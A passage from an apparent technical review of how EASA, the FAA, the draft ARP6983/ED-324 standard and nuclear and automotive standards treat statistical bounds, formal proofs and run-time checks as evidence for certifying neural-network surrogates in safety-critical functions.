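The error rate would be easier to use in a fault tree. Suppose an aircraft uses the braking-distance surrogate once per two-hour flight, and an under-estimate leads to an overrun only on very short runways, which account for one landing in 1,000. With the published bound of $4\times10^{-4}$, the rate of overruns is at most

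$$\frac{4\times10^{-4}\times10^{-3}}{2}=2\times10^{-7}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

This would be low enough for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. The multiplication assumes that under-estimates are no more common on short runways than elsewhere, which may be false if the training data contain few short runways. Even if the figure were sound, DO-178C gives engineers no way to substitute a measured error rate for objectives they cannot meet.

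### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the training process until the model performs well enough, generalises and is robust. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and measure performance on independent data. They must also show that converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware does not degrade it. EASA considers robustness to small input changes, noise and abnormal conditions. The techniques it is exploring as acceptable evidence include formal methods, run-time monitors and automatically generated tests.

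One objective, LM-04, requires quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on the data already seen. How useful such a bound is depends on which data engineers use. For an error score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $1-\delta$ the confidence and $M$ the number of different networks that the same data could have selected. For one finished network and fresh test data, $M=1$. With 181,000 samples and 95% confidence, the gap is then at most 0.3 percentage points. If engineers want to use the training data instead, $M$ has to count every network that training could have produced. For 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, about the size of a small ACAS Xu network, that is $2^{416{,}000}$, and the bound rises to 89 percentage points.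 More refined theories give tighter bounds, but for a surrogate the simplest solution is to generate fresh test data with the reference function.

Either way, the result bounds average performance under the distribution that produced the data. The robustness objective adds a worst-case element, though mainly for small changes around given inputs. Neither objective requires finding the largest error over the whole domain. EASA funded a research project, MLEAP, whose task, according to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, was to recommend methods and tools for meeting each requirement. This shows that the agency set some objectives before anyone had an agreed way to meet them.

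EASA will at first accept machine-learning components only at Level C or below. This excludes many of the functions for which researchers have built surrogates. Collision-avoidance software on airliners, for example, is normally developed to Level B, so an ACAS Xu network in a similar role would not qualify even with a complete proof.

### From guidance to rules in Europe

The concept paper is guidance. NPA 2025-07, the rulemaking proposal that builds on it, appeared in November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications through special conditions agreed for each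 project.

The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A surrogate that issues commands ten times a second leaves a pilot no time to judge each one, so it may belong in EASA's highest category, advanced automation. EASA included this category in its 2023 roadmap but deferred the guidance for it. A draft third issue of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until August 2026, now addresses the category.

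EASA (2026) also drew up questions for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to put to applicants. The questions cover where the operating domain ends, whether the evidence includes normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the applicant verified generalisation and robustness, and how the operator will detect data drift after installation. An applicant could use all four kinds of evidence to answer them.

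The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI used as a safety component. Under the revised dates reported in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026), the rules apply from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 to safety components in products that other EU safety laws cover. A surrogate in a power grid's protection system could fall into the first group, while one used only to find the cheapest generator settings probably would not. Some surrogates may fall outside the Act entirely, because the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude certain systems that use machine learning only to speed up established physics simulations or optimisation methods.

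### What the FAA asks for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. For each product, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence and record it in an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours fixed models over ones that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with low-criticality functions. At the end of September 2026, the agency had no draft policy on aircraft certification open for comment.

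In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics of a trained model for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Expected error is the average-case error, and the level of confidence is a statistical statement about the output. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Data completeness means that the data cover the domain of valid inputs. None of the six specifically requires a formal proof, but a proved limit on the network's slope would be strong evidence about sensitivity.

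The definition of behaviour treats outputs as intended if their inputs are inside the operating domain and unintended if they are outside it. The spike lies inside the domain, so its bad outputs would count as intended. The expected error would not reveal the spike either. Sensitivity would reveal it if the applicant reported the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, but probably not if they measured slopes at a few thousand random points.

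The required density of the data matters just as much. If completeness means having enough points to bound the error between them, a surrogate with ten inputs could need $10^{17}$ points. If it means only that the data include high and low values of every input, the heat-exchanger surrogates would have passed, even though every heat-flux profile in their training data had the same shape.

### A joint standard, still in draft

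Industry and regulators from both sides of the Atlantic are writing a common standard, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, as ED-324. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the end of 2026. As of October 2026, the standard appears to be unpublished.

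The first edition covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, which suits most surrogates, and developers may not use it above Level C. They must still do the usual hazard assessment, which determines how many objectives they must meet for the data, the model's requirements, training, verification and installation. The committee's outline treats safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error, which is close to the statistical view, and it does not single out formal proof. But it also classes an installed model as ordinary software, which is qualified only if it is correct. A surrogate that breaks its tolerance on one input in 10,000 could be acceptable under the first principle and incorrect under the second, depending on whether the written requirement allows a rate of errors.

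The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build the model instead of on the finished model. This objection is reasonable for surrogates. Much of the process evidence is meant to catch the mistakes people make when they collect and label data by hand. A surrogate's labels come from the reference function, so labelling errors are rare unless that function is wrong, and engineers can test the finished model on as many new inputs as their computing resources allow. But they can still choose the wrong inputs, as in the heat-exchanger study, and a review of how they chose the data might find that mistake sooner than a test on inputs from the same source.

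### Credit for proofs and fallbacks

Aviation rules already give some credit for formal proof. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace certain tests and reviews with mathematical analysis. They must either verify the analysis tool's output by other means or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the purpose. Neural-network verifiers have given wrong answers in competition, so their reliability is hard to show. But if a verifier writes out its proof, developers need to qualify only the program that checks the proof.

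Run-time designs have a different route to certification. Under ARP4754, the guideline for aircraft systems, developers may assign a lower assurance level to one part of a system if an independent part also prevents the failure. For a catastrophic failure, one of the two can be at Level A and the other at Level C. In principle, a backup controller and switch at Level A could therefore supervise a surrogate at Level C, even in a function too critical for a surrogate alone. Developers can make a good case for the independence of a Simplex switch that uses only the plant's state, but not for that of a gate that relies on the surrogate's own confidence.

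EASA's initial policy limits this route. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a machine-learning component's level. An applicant would have to settle with the agency whether an independent backup would justify lowering it.

### Nuclear plants, road vehicles and general industry

Nuclear regulators' treatment of probabilities also varies by country and application. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a 95% probability in best-estimate analyses of reactor accidents, which is why the 95/95 rule is so common there. But under its guidance on computers in reactor safety systems, a numerical reliability goal is not sufficient evidence on its own. British regulators have long accepted statistical tests as part of the case for a protection system, but they are reluctant to accept claims below about $10^{-4}$ failures per demand for a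 single computer-based system. Supporting a claim of $10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is feasible.

In September 2024, the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles but no numerical limits. The regulators expect more rigour as a system gains autonomy and as the consequences of its failure grow. A virtual sensor that adds a temperature to an operator's display would therefore need much less evidence than one that can shut down the reactor.

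IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard for general industry, makes the same division as aviation, with failure rates for random hardware faults and recommended development techniques for software. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A small surrogate with a computable reference function would probably belong to the second class. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's ideas into requirements. A separate ISO/IEC draft on verifying AI systems describes the formal methods of theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis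 as ways to prove properties of safety-critical systems.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, an All About Industries trade article that includes vendor material, describes the specification's approach as verifying the component, validating the whole system and running checks in operation. Simulation, replayed scenarios and robustness tests cover conditions too dangerous or rare to reproduce on a road.

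The table shows where each kind of evidence could help an applicant. None of the three requires a proof, so the entries for proofs show what one could contribute.

| Evidence | EASA | FAA | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bounds | Generalisation bounds; performance on independent data | Expected error; level of confidence | Validation of the whole system in simulation |
| Proofs over all inputs | Robustness to small changes; formal methods under study | Limit on sensitivity | Verification of the component |
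| Searches for failures | Abnormal and edge-case conditions | Examples of high sensitivity or wrong behaviour | Robustness tests; dangerous or rare scenarios |
| Run-time checks | Detection of drift and falling performance | Detection of inputs outside the operating domain | Checks in operation |

### Approvals so far

The clearest case of an accepted surrogate is in a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, where Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm with a compact neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper on how to show that the network complies. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the data and training process, and test results for accuracy and reliability.

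The function is at Level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The low level also meant that the case did not have to address the hardest questions, because DO-178C requires structural coverage and tracing of code to detailed requirements only at Level C and above. The approval is therefore good evidence that the FAA will accept a surrogate, but weak evidence of how it would judge one that controls an aircraft.

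In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first candidates, followed by traffic detection systems. Overrun warning is close to the task for which Airbus built its braking-distance surrogate. Both kinds of system inform the crew and leave control to them.

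Neither the regulators' documents nor the industry's accounts of them mention an authority approving or formally refusing a learned surrogate for a safety-critical control function. The published ACAS Xu standard uses the score tables, not the networks. Unpublished approvals may exist, since companies rarely publish their certification files and military authorities have their own procedures. But as of late 2026, EASA does not yet accept civil aviation applications to put a surrogate in sole control of a Level A function, and the draft joint standard does not cover them.
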